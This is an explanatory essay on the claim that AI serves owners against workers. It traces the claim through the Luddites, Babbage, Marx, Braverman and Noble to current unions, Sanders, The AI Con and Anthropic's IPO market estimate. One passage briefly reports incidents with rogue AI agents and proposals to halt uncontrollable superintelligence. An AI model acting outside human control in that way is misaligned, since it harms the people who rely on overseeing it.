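# The argument that AI is a weapon of class war against workers

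## What do critics mean when they call AI class war?

Critics who call AI class war argue that it does most of its harm because owners and employers use it against workers. They expect companies to replace some people with software, pay others less, and more closely monitor those who remain. These critics include trade unionists, socialists, and politicians who campaign against tech billionaires. Their reasoning dates back to the Luddites and Karl Marx, but they now mainly target generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

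The writer and organiser Kelly Hayes (2026) interviewed the sociologist Alex Hanna for *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, a podcast episode for the American news site Truthout. Hanna described AI as "a cudgel against the working class." Hayes said at the start of the episode that businesses prize AI for its promise to eliminate workers, and that some people have already felt the effects, but that employers far more often use it to "surveil, control, and devalue workers."

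In October 2025, the socialist magazine Jacobin published *The AI Gold Rush Is Cover for a Class War*, which the journal Socialism and Democracy reposted. The article argues that Meta and other technology firms were using the AI boom as an excuse to dismiss people, rehire at lower wages and give the remaining staff extra tasks for the same pay. "AI is not the cause of the layoffs but their justification," it says. The firms had plenty of cash and cheap credit, and according to the article, neither financial strain nor real automation explained most of the cuts.

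Union leaders tend to be less suspicious of the technology than other critics are, but they are just as suspicious of its buyers. Liz Shuler is president of the AFL-CIO, an American federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). In April 2026 she called unregulated AI the biggest threat to working people "of our lifetime," but denied that workers were against technology. "What we are is anti-greed," she said, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*.

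One critic who calls AI class war may mean that it is a tool for degrading work, another that it is a pretext for layoffs, and a third that it is a powerful technology that needs rules.

### The vocabulary

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code from patterns it has learned in large bodies of data. A large language model, or LLM, is the kind that works with text. It learns from a vast amount of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a socialist survey of the subject, Hart-Landsberg (2026) points out that "AI" covers many technologies, but that one kind dominates the news and the financial markets. His examples of that kind include ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. A critic of these products may have no complaint about other AI, such as software for medical research.

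In this argument, a class is a group of people who share a place in the economy, and the two that matter are those who live by owning firms and those who live by wages. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive as pay for their work, rather than as profits, rent or interest. If a country has an income of 100, of which 60 is pay, and new machines raise income to 120 and pay to 66, workers earn more but their share drops from 60 to 55 per cent. Critics who complain about a falling share are therefore making a claim about how income is divided, which can be true even while living standards rise.

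They often make the harsher claim as well. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a 2025 report by Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labour, compares today's American economy with that of 1973. Productivity has risen by 150 per cent and corporate profits by more than 370 per cent, while the average worker's real wage has fallen by nearly $30 a week. The wage figure covers production and non-supervisory employees and measures weekly earnings, so it falls if people work fewer hours, even if their hourly pay stays the same. Nearly all of these changes also happened before generative AI, so they are a reason to ask who will receive the next round of gains but don't prove the answer.

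Bargaining power is a side's ability to push wages and conditions its way, and it depends on what that side can do if there is no deal. Suppose an hour of a translator's work is worth $50 to an agency, and she could earn $20 elsewhere. Any wage between those figures leaves both better off than no deal. Then a program becomes available that could do her work, producing rougher translations and leaving the agency $15 after costs for each hour of her work it replaced. The most the agency will pay her falls from $50 to $35 an hour, even if it never uses the program, because above $35 it would do better by replacing her.

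This is why the critics' argument does not depend on AI being as good as a person. *Artificial Intelligence as Class Struggle*, by New Zealand's International Socialist Organisation, argues that many employers ask only whether software can support a "good enough" process that drives wages down. That process includes deskilling, the redesign of a job so that it needs less knowledge and its holder is easier to replace, and algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Neither has to involve displacement, the transfer of tasks from people to machines with a loss of jobs, hours or hiring.

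Class-war critics mostly fear software that does exactly what the employer bought it to do. This is the opposite of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended.

For the same reason, their pessimism is limited to AI under its present owners. "Does AI and robotics have some positive things? Yeah," Sanders said at a press conference with union leaders, according to Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* in The Hill. He then asked how to make it improve human life instead of enriching Elon Musk and his friends. Further to the left, Nuno Teles, in Jacobin's *AI Isn't Coming for Our Jobs. It's Coming for Our Wages* (2026), tells socialists to resist both predictions of a jobs apocalypse and the temptations of Luddism. He expects bosses to use AI to hold down pay, but thinks that under public control it could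 help get rid of drudgery.

### Five claims in one

People tend to accept or reject the critique whole. It contains at least five claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. Owners want AI in order to cut the cost and the power of labour.
2. AI, as employers actually deploy it, does cut them.
3. Owners have the political power to keep it that way.
4. The harm comes from ownership and not from the systems themselves.
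5. Changing who controls AI would cure it.

A company's motive for buying software can easily differ from the software's effect. A company can buy software to shrink its payroll and find that the software is no use, or buy it for some innocent purpose and discover a year later that it needs fewer people. Corporate documents are evidence of owners' motives, but only evidence from labour markets and workplaces can show the effects.

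Critics also disagree about whether the harm to workers is intended. In February 2026 the television anchor Chris Hayes wrote that tech billionaires wanted to do to white-collar workers what globalisation had done to blue-collar ones. Jacobin's *The Class War on White-Collar Workers Is Just More Capitalism* (2026), a reply from the left, rejects the idea of a coordinated vendetta against office workers and attributes the layoffs to "capitalism working exactly as intended." The International Communist League, a Trotskyist organisation, similarly argues that whether or not Amazon's chairman, Jeff Bezos, is uniquely evil, any firm that can reduce its labour costs must do so or lose to its rivals. If that is right, a kind email from a chief executive does not refute the charge of class war and a callous one adds little support for it, and replacing bad billionaires with good ones would not help.

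The claim about political power turns a grievance about workplaces into a theory of who rules. If voters and unions could easily change the rules, owners' intentions would matter much less. The October 2025 Jacobin article attributes the industry's secure position to subsidies, permissive regulation and political capture. In a press release, the AFL-CIO accuses some members of Congress and the White House of trying to shield AI companies from liability and oversight. Both describe influence, but whether it is strong enough to defeat organised opposition is a separate question. The unions still lobby the government, which implies they believe it can be persuaded.

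There are three positions on what causes the harm and how to fix it. The ownership thesis is that the harm comes from who owns and deploys AI, so the same system could do good in other hands. The design thesis is that owners' interests are built into the technology, so changing the owner is not enough. The systems thesis is that some of the gravest harms come from how AI systems behave, whoever owns them. The disagreement between the first two is much older than LLMs. Aradau and Bunz (2022) trace it to early readers of Marx, who treated the politics of technology as a matter of property rights, and to the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who objected that purposes of domination "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus."

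### Who is making the argument

Four camps share the language, and they want different things.

Union reformers accept that private companies will keep owning AI, but they want workers to have a say in how employers use it. In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95 per cent said AI should not be used for hiring, firing or setting pay. This is strong evidence of what workers want, but it doesn't show how common these uses are. When politicians of left and right suggested that AI firms give the federal government equity and share the returns, Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told Semafor that this had not been the federation's vision.

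Anti-oligarchy politicians focus on a few very rich men. An oligarchy is rule by a few such people, and critics apply the word to the leaders and financiers of the big technology firms. At an April 2026 event with union leaders, covered in Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), Sanders named Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Ellison and said that "what they want to do is replace human workers." His staff's report proposes measures including a 32-hour week without loss of pay, worker-elected directors and a tax on robots.

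Marxists think neither of these groups goes far enough. They see AI as the newest episode in a long contest between capital's drive to automate and labour's resistance, as the philosopher Pasquinelli (2026) describes it in *Vectors for Workers*. Their solution is collective ownership of production. They can be harsh towards others on the left. When Sanders proposed a public wealth fund with a stake in AI companies, Evan Blake called it a bailout of the monopolies in *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026).

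The last camp thinks AI is mostly hype. Its best-known text is *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They dismiss estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity as fantasy, and the answer on the book's jacket to whether AI will replace all our jobs is "LOL." But they think the industry's claims give managers a licence to treat people like machines. Hanna told GeekWire that AI is unlikely to take your job but will probably "make your job shittier."

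These positions overlap. Reich (2026), a former US labour secretary, describes a Washington conference at which Sanders shared top billing with Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Both attacked the corporate oligarchs behind AI, and the demands included a halt to the technology because of its risks to jobs and to the human species. Sanders has also joined Representative Greg Casar in proposing to stop the development of "superintelligent" AI that humans cannot control, after a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (2026). That proposal makes little sense if the only problem is who owns AI. Among the Marxists, Eliana Como, in International Viewpoint's *Technology creates monsters. The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, denies that technology is neutral but then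 locates the problem in the economic system rather than in technology itself.

Critics disagree most about whether AI will replace most workers, with some expecting it to and others thinking it can't. Garrison Lovely belongs to the first group. In Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), an extract from his book, he takes seriously the industry's drive to build machines that can do every job. If it succeeds, he writes, the result could look like a worldwide game of musical chairs, in which your position depends on the wealth you held when your work stopped being worth paying for. The Senate staff's report leans the same way. The staff asked ChatGPT to predict which tasks in the federal government's catalogue of job descriptions machines could perform, and arrived at a figure of nearly 100 million American jobs lost in ten years, including 89 per cent of fast-food and counter jobs.

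On their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) made fun of these critics of AI companies for using an AI company's chatbot to do labour research. They are right about the number, because a chatbot's guess about 2035 should carry no weight as evidence of job losses. The staff themselves concede that the exercise has all of ChatGPT's limitations and that nobody knows what will happen. But a worthless estimate doesn't show that the losses won't come. Bender and Hanna were writing their book in late 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

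Both sides conclude that employers are using AI against workers and that workers should organise, but they have reason to plan differently. If the translator's program works badly, the agency is bluffing, and its threat works only while she believes it. Showing people how badly the software performs can then help defend wages. Merchant (2026) takes a position close to this view in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, a conversation with Hanna, in which AI mostly makes workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. If the program is good and getting better, debunking it won't help the translator, and she needs a contract, a law or a share in the agency before the ceiling on her pay falls below what she could earn elsewhere.

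## Where does the argument come from?

In 1811, English stocking makers faced much the same threat as the translator, competition from rougher work at a lower price. Framework knitters in Nottinghamshire made stockings on hand-powered frames, which most of them rented from merchants called hosiers. Knitters shaped a good stocking on the frame, but some hosiers wanted "cut-ups", which workers cut from a wide piece of knitted cloth and sewed together. These sold for less and soon came apart at the seams. The knitters' campaign against cut-ups and the accompanying wage cuts gave English the word "Luddite".

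### What the Luddites broke

*Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* (Griffin) describes how knitters entered workshops in the village of Arnold in February and early March 1811, removed the jack-wires from the frames and left them in local churches. The knitters offered to return the wires if the hosiers paid fair prices in money rather than goods, employed only people who had served an apprenticeship, and stopped using wide frames for cut-ups. The hosiers refused. On the night of 11 March, a crowd destroyed about 60 frames at Arnold. By the end of February 1812 the total had reached 624, according to a figure quoted in *The Luddites* (Russell, 1906). Threatening letters were sent in the name of Ned Ludd, a man who was supposed to have smashed stocking frames in Leicestershire in 1779.

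The attackers chose their targets with some care. At Bulwell in November 1811, one of them was shot dead, but the others forced their way into a hosier's house and smashed the wide frames and the furniture. They left the standard frames alone. In *General Ludd's Triumph*, a song of the period, the general's wrath is "entirely confined to wide frames" and to people who cut the old prices. The song is propaganda, but a magistrate gave much the same account in a February 1812 letter to the Home Office, which is included in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a collection of documents for schools. He reported that in many places a fifth of the frame workers had been unemployed before the trouble started, and that some hosiers had taken the opportunity to give out work at reduced prices. The frame-breakers mostly attacked those hosiers. They rarely stole, and some cloth that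 one of them took at Clifton was returned the next day.

The Luddites did not always show this restraint, though later admirers have made it sound perfect. A reward poster in the same collection describes an attack at Lenton in January 1812 on five frames, all "working at the FULL PRICE". The men who worked them signed a statement that they had no complaint against their employers (perhaps under pressure, since the employers were paying for the poster). Griffin adds that the Luddites came to break some standard frames too, either because hosiers paid reduced rates on them or because women operated them. One objection to the wide frames was that they let hosiers replace men with lower-paid women. The knitters were defending both the customary wage and a trade that kept other poor people out.

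In Yorkshire, croppers objected to the machine itself. They finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with heavy hand shears, and the shearing frame needed far less skill. In April 1812 about 300 people destroyed the frames at a mill in Horbury. Soldiers beat off an attack on another mill, at Rawfolds, where two Luddites died. A group of Luddites then assassinated the mill owner William Horsfall. In Lancashire, the main targets were power looms, and machine-breaking overlapped with food riots and radical politics.

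Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, treated the Midlands and Yorkshire campaigns as different kinds of protest. In the Midlands, he argued, frame-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages without strike funds, and if one stopped work, a neighbour could take it over. Breaking a frame prevented anyone from working it and put the loss on the hosier who owned it. Even workers who feared new machines distinguished between them. Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. The size of a jenny determined who could own it. Hobsbawm took this as conscious resistance to machines in the hands of capitalists, although he warned against reading too much into it.

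The state sided with the owners, sending 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities executed 17 men the following year. This repression largely ended organised machine-breaking in the cloth trades, but the tactic sometimes worked. Hobsbawm credits the Wiltshire shearmen's attacks of 1802 with delaying mechanisation there, and after farm labourers smashed threshing machines across southern England in 1830, the machines did not return on anything like the old scale.

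The standard reply to the Luddites dates from their own time. In a Manchester handbill of March 1812, a writer signing as "An Old Weaver" told spinners and weavers that machinery had made cloth cheap, that cheap cloth sold more, and that four times as many of them now had work. The economist David Ricardo also thought at first that machinery would benefit every class, but he came to doubt it, as Liu (2025) describes in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*. In the chapter on machinery that Ricardo added to his *Principles* in 1821, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on labour. He sets half his workers to build a machine, and after taking his usual £2,000 profit he has only £5,500 left for wages the next year. His profit is unchanged, but the work that £7,500 used to pay for is gone. Whether anyone rehires those workers depends on what happens to profits and prices afterwards.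 Ricardo thought there were good reasons to hope they would be rehired, but no guarantee.

Twentieth-century critics mostly took their view of the Luddites from E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), which set out to rescue the croppers, stockingers and hand-loom weavers from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Thompson presented Luddism as a response to the state withdrawing its protection of trades, and the chronology supports him. Parliament repealed the old apprenticeship laws for the woollen trades in 1809. Weavers petitioned, once with a supposed 130,000 signatures, and got nothing useful. Thompson also changed what many on the left meant by class. For him, class is a relationship that "happens" when people who share experiences come to feel that their interests are the same as each other's and opposed to someone else's, so he would have objected to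 defining it only by a person's place in the economy. On that view, today's translators and warehouse workers are not a class until they begin to act like one, even if they share an employer and a threat.

### Babbage and the price of skill

The Luddites knew that hosiers were saving money by using less skilled people. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, explained this saving in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832). Adam Smith had argued that dividing a job among several people made them faster. Babbage added that it also lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill that each part of the job needs.

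A ten-hour job costs $500 if a skilled worker earning $50 an hour does all of it. If only two of those hours need her skill, the employer can pay her $100 for them and pay someone else $15 an hour for the other eight, which brings the total to $220. The employer saves 56 per cent although nobody works any faster. The skilled worker now needs five such jobs to fill ten hours, so there will be less work for people like her unless the lower price brings in five times as many orders.

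Babbage calculated the wages for making a pound of pins. Ten people shared the work, which took a little over seven and a half hours and cost about 13 pence. The man who whitened the pins earned six shillings a day, while the women who fixed the heads on, which took more than half the total time, earned one shilling and threepence. If the whitener had made the whole pound himself, just as quickly, his wages would have come to 46 pence.

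Babbage thought the principle worked equally well for mental labour. His example was Gaspard de Prony, who had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables for the French revolutionary government. De Prony had five or six eminent mathematicians choose the formulae and seven or eight competent ones turn them into numbers. Another 60 to 80 people then did nothing but add and subtract. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and Babbage noted that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. He intended his first calculating machine, the Difference Engine, to replace the people who added and subtracted.

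Splitting up a job makes it easier to mechanise, but it can also make mechanising less worthwhile. A machine that takes over the eight easy hours now has to cost less than a worker paid $15 an hour, rather than one paid $50. Marx later gave an example from the English canals, where women sometimes hauled the boats because they were cheaper than horses.

Whittaker (2023), in *Origin Stories*, connects computing and factory management to slavery. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who became president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argues that planters in the West Indies were dividing, timing and recording work well before British factories did so on the same scale. Planters ranked enslaved people by how much labour they could perform, and account books for managing plantations circulated in Britain alongside manuals for industry. Babbage advised factory owners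 to collect similar data on how many workers a task needed, how fast they worked and what each produced. He also designed a clock that showed an owner when a watchman had missed his rounds. Whittaker concludes that surveillance and control belong to the "core logics of computation", so giving computers to kinder owners would not be enough.

Whittaker shows convincingly that plantations had modern management, and that Babbage hoped to discipline labour. Her evidence that he borrowed from plantations is weaker. It consists mainly of resemblances between the two sets of records, and of a note in which he cited an article on the slave trade. She acknowledges that he wrote little about slavery, which he opposed. She also interprets his insistence that the engines print their results as a way to watch the operator, but a more obvious reason is that printing straight from the machine would avoid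 the many errors that copyists and typesetters made in mathematical tables. Babbage never finished either engine, and the engineers who built electronic computers in the 1940s mostly worked out the design again for themselves. Whittaker's essay is therefore better evidence about what Babbage wanted from computing than about what computers must do.

### Marx on machinery

Babbage warned workers that strikes backfire, because a desperate owner will look for a machine to replace the strikers. Andrew Ure, another admirer of factories, was blunter in 1835. He celebrated the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that manufacturers had commissioned after a strike, as proof that "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". So the first writers to describe machines in print as weapons against workers were recommending them. Karl Marx took the idea from such writers in the first volume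 of *Capital* (1867), but drew the opposite conclusion.

Marx's long chapter on machinery depends on a distinction between the capacity to work and the work itself, which Qin and Cheon (2026) explain in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*. An employer buys labour power, which is a person's capacity to work for a certain time, and then has to get actual work out of it. Suppose a worker produces enough in the first six hours of a ten-hour day to cover her wage. In the other four she produces what Marx called surplus value, which the employer keeps. The employer can increase it by lengthening the day or speeding up the work. It can also grow if machines elsewhere make food and clothes cheaper, because five hours' work may then cover a wage that buys her the same living as before, leaving the employer five hours instead of four. She is no poorer, but her share of the value she produces has dropped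 from 60 per cent to 50.

Most economists reject the theory of value behind these sums, but Marx's account of how machines change a worker's position can hold without it. A machine that needs little strength or training lets the owner hire women and children in place of men. A machine also loses value while it stands idle, which gives the owner a reason to run it for longer. And the people it displaces compete for the remaining jobs, which weakens the position of everyone who still has one.

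Marx also thought that employers used machines deliberately to defeat strikes. He claimed that one could write a whole history of inventions since 1830 whose sole purpose was to give capital "weapons against the revolts of the working-class". He cited testimony to a royal commission by James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer. Nasmyth said that after the engineers' strike of 1851 he had introduced improved machinery, cut the number of men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and made more money.

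This is good evidence of motive, but motive can prove little about results. Employers bought the self-acting mule to weaken the spinners, and it mostly failed to do so. The economic historian William Lazonick found in 1979 that the men who minded the new mules in Lancashire kept much of their authority, supervised their own assistants and built some of the strongest unions in Britain.

Marx was more critical of the Luddites than Thompson was. He wrote that it took time and experience before workers learned to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital", and to attack the way owners used machines instead of the machines themselves. He argued that machinery in itself shortens and lightens labour, but that it lengthens the day and makes the work more intense when capitalists use it. Socialists who hold the ownership thesis still rely on this passage. Marx was not entirely consistent,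 though. Twenty years earlier he had written that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist, which makes the machine sound like the cause of the social order. Marcuse's claim that domination is built into machines develops this second view.

The text that Marxists most often apply to AI is the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages from notebooks that Marx filled in 1857 and 1858 but never published. The notebooks are now known as the *Grundrisse*. The fragment describes a factory so automatic that the worker stands beside production as its watchman and regulator. Wealth then depends less on hours of labour than on accumulated science and skill, which Marx called the "general intellect" and which owners have absorbed into their machines. Marx saw a contradiction in this, because capital keeps reducing the labour that production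 needs while still measuring wealth by labour time. He hoped that the system would break down and leave people with free time to develop themselves.

This passage appeals to critics of large language models because a company that trains a model on the writing of millions of people has turned something like a general intellect into private property. The Fragment is less reliable as a forecast. In *Capital*, Marx did not repeat its prediction of a breakdown, and the German scholar Michael Heinrich argues that Marx had realised it was mistaken. Marx expected there that displaced workers would form a reserve of cheap labour that owners would find new ways to use. Liu therefore regards Ricardo as more worried than Marx about lasting technological unemployment, even though Marx has the gloomier reputation.

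### Braverman, Noble and the engineers

Marxists paid little attention to the details of work for decades afterwards. Harry Braverman, an American who had been a coppersmith before he went into publishing, revived the subject in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He gave the "Babbage principle" its name, and argued that employers use it to gain control as well as to save money. A craftsman who plans his own work knows things his employer does not, including how long the work ought to take. The employer can take that knowledge away by separating conception from execution, so that managers plan the work and workers carry it out.

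Braverman found the method set out openly in the writings of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the founder of "scientific management". Taylor's method was to collect what workers knew about a job, time each motion, and have a planning office write instructions for every step. Braverman saw no reason why this should be limited to factories, and he described how typing, filing and even computer programming were being broken up in the same way, with a few people designing the work and many more keying it in. His most important addition to the argument was this extension to office work, which meant that an education and an office job gave no lasting protection.

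Other scholars objected almost immediately. Qin and Cheon summarise the complaint that Braverman romanticised craft work and made workers look passive. Andrew Friedman pointed out that managers often give people room to use their judgement, because close control provokes resistance and wastes talent. Richard Edwards showed that large firms also hold on to workers with rules, grades and career ladders. The sociologist Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where men on piece rates treated beating their quotas as a game. They enjoyed it, so they worked hard for the firm with little need for close supervision.

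Historians and sociologists also questioned whether skill was declining at all. Braverman studied particular jobs, which can lose skill even as the workforce as a whole gains it. If ten draughtsmen are reduced to pushing buttons while the economy replaces a hundred farmhands with a hundred nurses, average skill rises. In 1983 the sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the American evidence and found upgrading in some places, downgrading in others, and little sign of a large overall change. That is a serious problem for the claim that deskilling is a law of capitalism, though particular jobs can still lose skill. Managers may still want to deskill work, as Braverman said, but be unable to do it across a whole economy.

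In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble tried to show managers choosing between two ways to automate machine tools, which cut metal into parts, in the decade after the Second World War. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the drawing of the part into mathematical instructions on tape, which the machinist loaded. Record-playback still relied on the machinist's skill, whereas numerical control offered a way to move that skill into the office.

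General Electric had a working record-playback system in the late 1940s, but American industry adopted numerical control instead. Noble gave several reasons. The US Air Force paid for numerical control and later bought over a hundred of the machines for its contractors, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology preferred a mathematically elegant system. Managers liked the idea of not depending on machinists who could set their own pace. Noble concluded that power had as much to do with the outcome as efficiency. If he was right, the harm began well before anybody decided how to use the finished machine, when owners and their sponsors chose which machine to develop.

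His critics reply that the Air Force had a technical reason for its choice. It wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces that no machinist could reliably cut by hand, and a machine can't play back a movement that nobody can make. A recording also preserved the machinist's errors, and any design change required a new recording. These points weaken the claim that record-playback could have done everything numerical control did, but much ordinary metalwork was simple enough for either method.

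The later history of the machines weakens Noble's conclusion more than his account of why managers chose them. Noble himself reported that numerical control still needed skilled people, because tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes. By the 1980s many machines had their own computers, and the researcher Maryellen Kelley found many American factories where machinists wrote the programs or helped write them. Many of the managers who had chosen the technology partly to remove machinists' discretion later found it profitable to restore some of it.

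### From the Google protests to *The AI Con*

Braverman described programmers as victims of the process, but in 2018 some of their successors decided they could also stop it. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for using AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. That November around 20,000 Google staff walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and their demands included an employee representative on the board. Whittaker helped organise the walkout.

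The two protests added the idea that people who build AI are employees too and can refuse to build it, though neither protest was about machines taking jobs. The protesters won because Google needed them and could not easily replace them, an advantage most workers facing automation don't have. Their win proved temporary, as Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. They warned about the models' energy use, the prejudices in their training text, and readers' tendency to assume that fluent text reflects understanding. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. She set conditions for doing so, and in December the company told her it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

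A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from charitable foundations, so that researchers could study AI without working for the companies that sell it. Alex Hanna left Google to join her. Gebru and two colleagues soon wrote about the low-paid people, many of them in poor countries, who label data and filter out violent material so that AI products can work. This was a useful correction to the class-war critique, which had focused on the workers AI replaces and said much less about the workers AI depends on. Gebru's dismissal also gave critics a new reason to care about who owns AI laboratories, because owners can influence what the public learns about their products.

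The argument reached a much larger audience after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In May 2023, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" in the *New Yorker*. He compared AI to a management consultancy, which executives hire partly so that they can blame it for layoffs they wanted anyway. They can blame an algorithm in the same way. Chiang asked whether AI could do anything other than sharpen the knife of capitalism, and said it was up to the people who build it to answer. He also defended the Luddites, who he said left a machine alone if its owner paid well. That was broadly true in the Midlands, but at Lenton they broke frames whose workers were paid the full rate.

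The journalist Brian Merchant turned the comparison into a book, *Blood in the Machine*, which came out in September 2023 while Hollywood writers were on strike, partly over AI. He told the Luddites' story with heroes and villains, and cast the mill owners as forerunners of the founders of Uber and Amazon. His main contribution was to make "Luddite" a name people would adopt with pride. The book follows Thompson and Hobsbawm in its view of what the Luddites wanted, and it is persuasive that they had reasonable grievances and few legal ways to pursue them. It can't settle what the comparison implies for policy, since machine-made cloth did eventually clothe the poor better, though too late to help most of the hand-loom weavers.

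Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) departs from this tradition by arguing that hype can do the damage whether or not the software works. The spinning mules Marx wrote about and the machine tools Noble wrote about did work. Chiang's comparison of AI to a management consultant is closer to Bender and Hanna's view, since the consultant needn't give good advice to do damage. This made the critique independent of any forecast about technical progress, which is convenient for critics who distrust the industry's forecasts, but it also encouraged some of them to assume that the software would stay bad.

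If the software is good, it also undermines an older assumption. Writers on machinery from Babbage to Braverman generally expected owners to divide a job first and then mechanise the simple parts. Liu notes that language models can take on cognitive tasks that used to be safe from automation. In the ten-hour job, software that did the eight easy hours would save the employer at most $120. Software that did the two skilled hours would save up to $100 and replace the worker paid $50 an hour.

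## Is replacing workers the aim of those who build and buy AI?

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which an American company describes itself to investors before it first sells them shares. It put its potential market at about $40 trillion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (2026). The figure is based on the economic value of the work done by knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information, such as lawyers, accountants and programmers. It is larger than the yearly output of the American economy, so it must include work done in other countries.

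A seller of business software would normally estimate its market from what businesses spend on software. That is almost $1.5 trillion a year outside China, according to an analyst quoted in Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic's figure is about 27 times as large because it is based on work rather than software spending. In August, when investors expected a figure of $30 trillion, the venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Fortune (2026) that Claude arguably replaces human work from end to end when it writes code. He said the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output."

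The $40 trillion figure is a poor forecast of Anthropic's sales, and it leaves open whether Claude is supposed to help knowledge workers or replace them. Companies choose such numbers to impress. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* points out that these estimates have always involved guesswork, and that Uber once counted every car journey as part of its market. A company that sold spades could also count the value of all the world's digging as its market without wanting anybody to stop digging. But the figure does show that Anthropic wanted investors to compare its product with labour rather than with other software.

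Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing mentions job displacement only as a possible cost to Anthropic and does not mention deskilling at all. This is weak evidence of indifference to workers, because the purpose of a prospectus is to warn investors.

### Assisting or replacing

A better way to judge the pitch is to ask where the money would come from. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, calculate that Anthropic would need yearly revenue of $519 billion by 2031 to justify a $2 trillion valuation. They assume that investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, that the shares will then sell for 21.3 times profits, and that the company keeps 23.7 per cent of its revenue as profit after tax. But over five years, those assumptions give about $640 billion. A round figure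 between the two estimates is $600 billion.

$600 billion is 1.5 per cent of $40 trillion. At that rate, an employer who pays an accountant $100,000 a year would spend $1,500 on AI for her, and would recover the cost if the software saved her 36 minutes in a 40-hour week. On this arithmetic, Anthropic could earn everything it needs from tools that make people slightly faster, without anyone having to lose a job.

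The result is very different if the AI does the accountant's job. Employers will want a large discount for replacing a person with software, and competition between AI companies will push the price down further. If AI sells for a tenth of the wage it replaces, $600 billion of revenue means employers stop paying $6 trillion in wages, or 15 per cent of the market. At half the wage, the figure is $1.2 trillion. Little of this money would return to workers as pay from Anthropic. According to Fried, the company takes in $6.6 million per employee. At that rate it would need only about 90,000 people to earn $600 billion.

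The two calculations are the extremes, and real revenue would come from a mixture. Today's spending is compatible with either. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter of 2026 these payments were less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses. Revenue of $600 billion would equal 40 per cent of what businesses outside China now spend on software, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to go after wage budgets as well.

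A tool that assists a worker does not necessarily protect her job. If ten accountants each save a tenth of their time, nine can do the same work. The employer, not the AI company, decides whether to keep the tenth accountant, and that depends on whether the firm has more work for her.

### What companies tell investors and customers

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff collected statements for their October 2025 report in which companies describe what they are buying or selling. The bluntest come from developers of self-driving trucks. Kodiak lists an "increase in driver wages since 2014" on a slide as part of "the problem". Aurora offered to cut its customers' driver costs by roughly 24 to 40 per cent, and listed "no workers compensation" (the insurance that covers injuries at work) and "no ongoing driver training" as advantages. These companies plainly aim to replace the driver, but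 their main product isn't generative AI.

Some companies that sell AI for office work are almost as direct. Artisan, which sells AI sales agents, told companies on San Francisco billboards to "stop hiring humans", though this was presumably meant to provoke. Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate work in general, called its potential market "absurdly large", citing workers' total income much as Anthropic later did. Salesforce advertises "digital labor" that can "lower costs". The staff conclude that AI companies acknowledge a goal of making it "easier to pay workers less". That is a fair description of Aurora and Kodiak but a stretch for Salesforce, since almost every seller of business software promises lower costs.

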